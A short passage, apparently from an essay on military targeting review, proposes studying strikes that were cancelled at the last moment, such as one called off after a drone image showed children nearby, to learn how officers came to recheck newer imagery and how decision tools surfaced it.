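Commanders could correct some of this by also reviewing strikes and plans that someone stopped at the last moment. If an officer cancelled a strike because a fresh drone image showed children outside the building, the reviewer could find out what made the officer look again, how long it took, and whether the tool had made the newer image easy to find. Instructors could then give other officers the same recommendation and see how many of them looked for a newer image.
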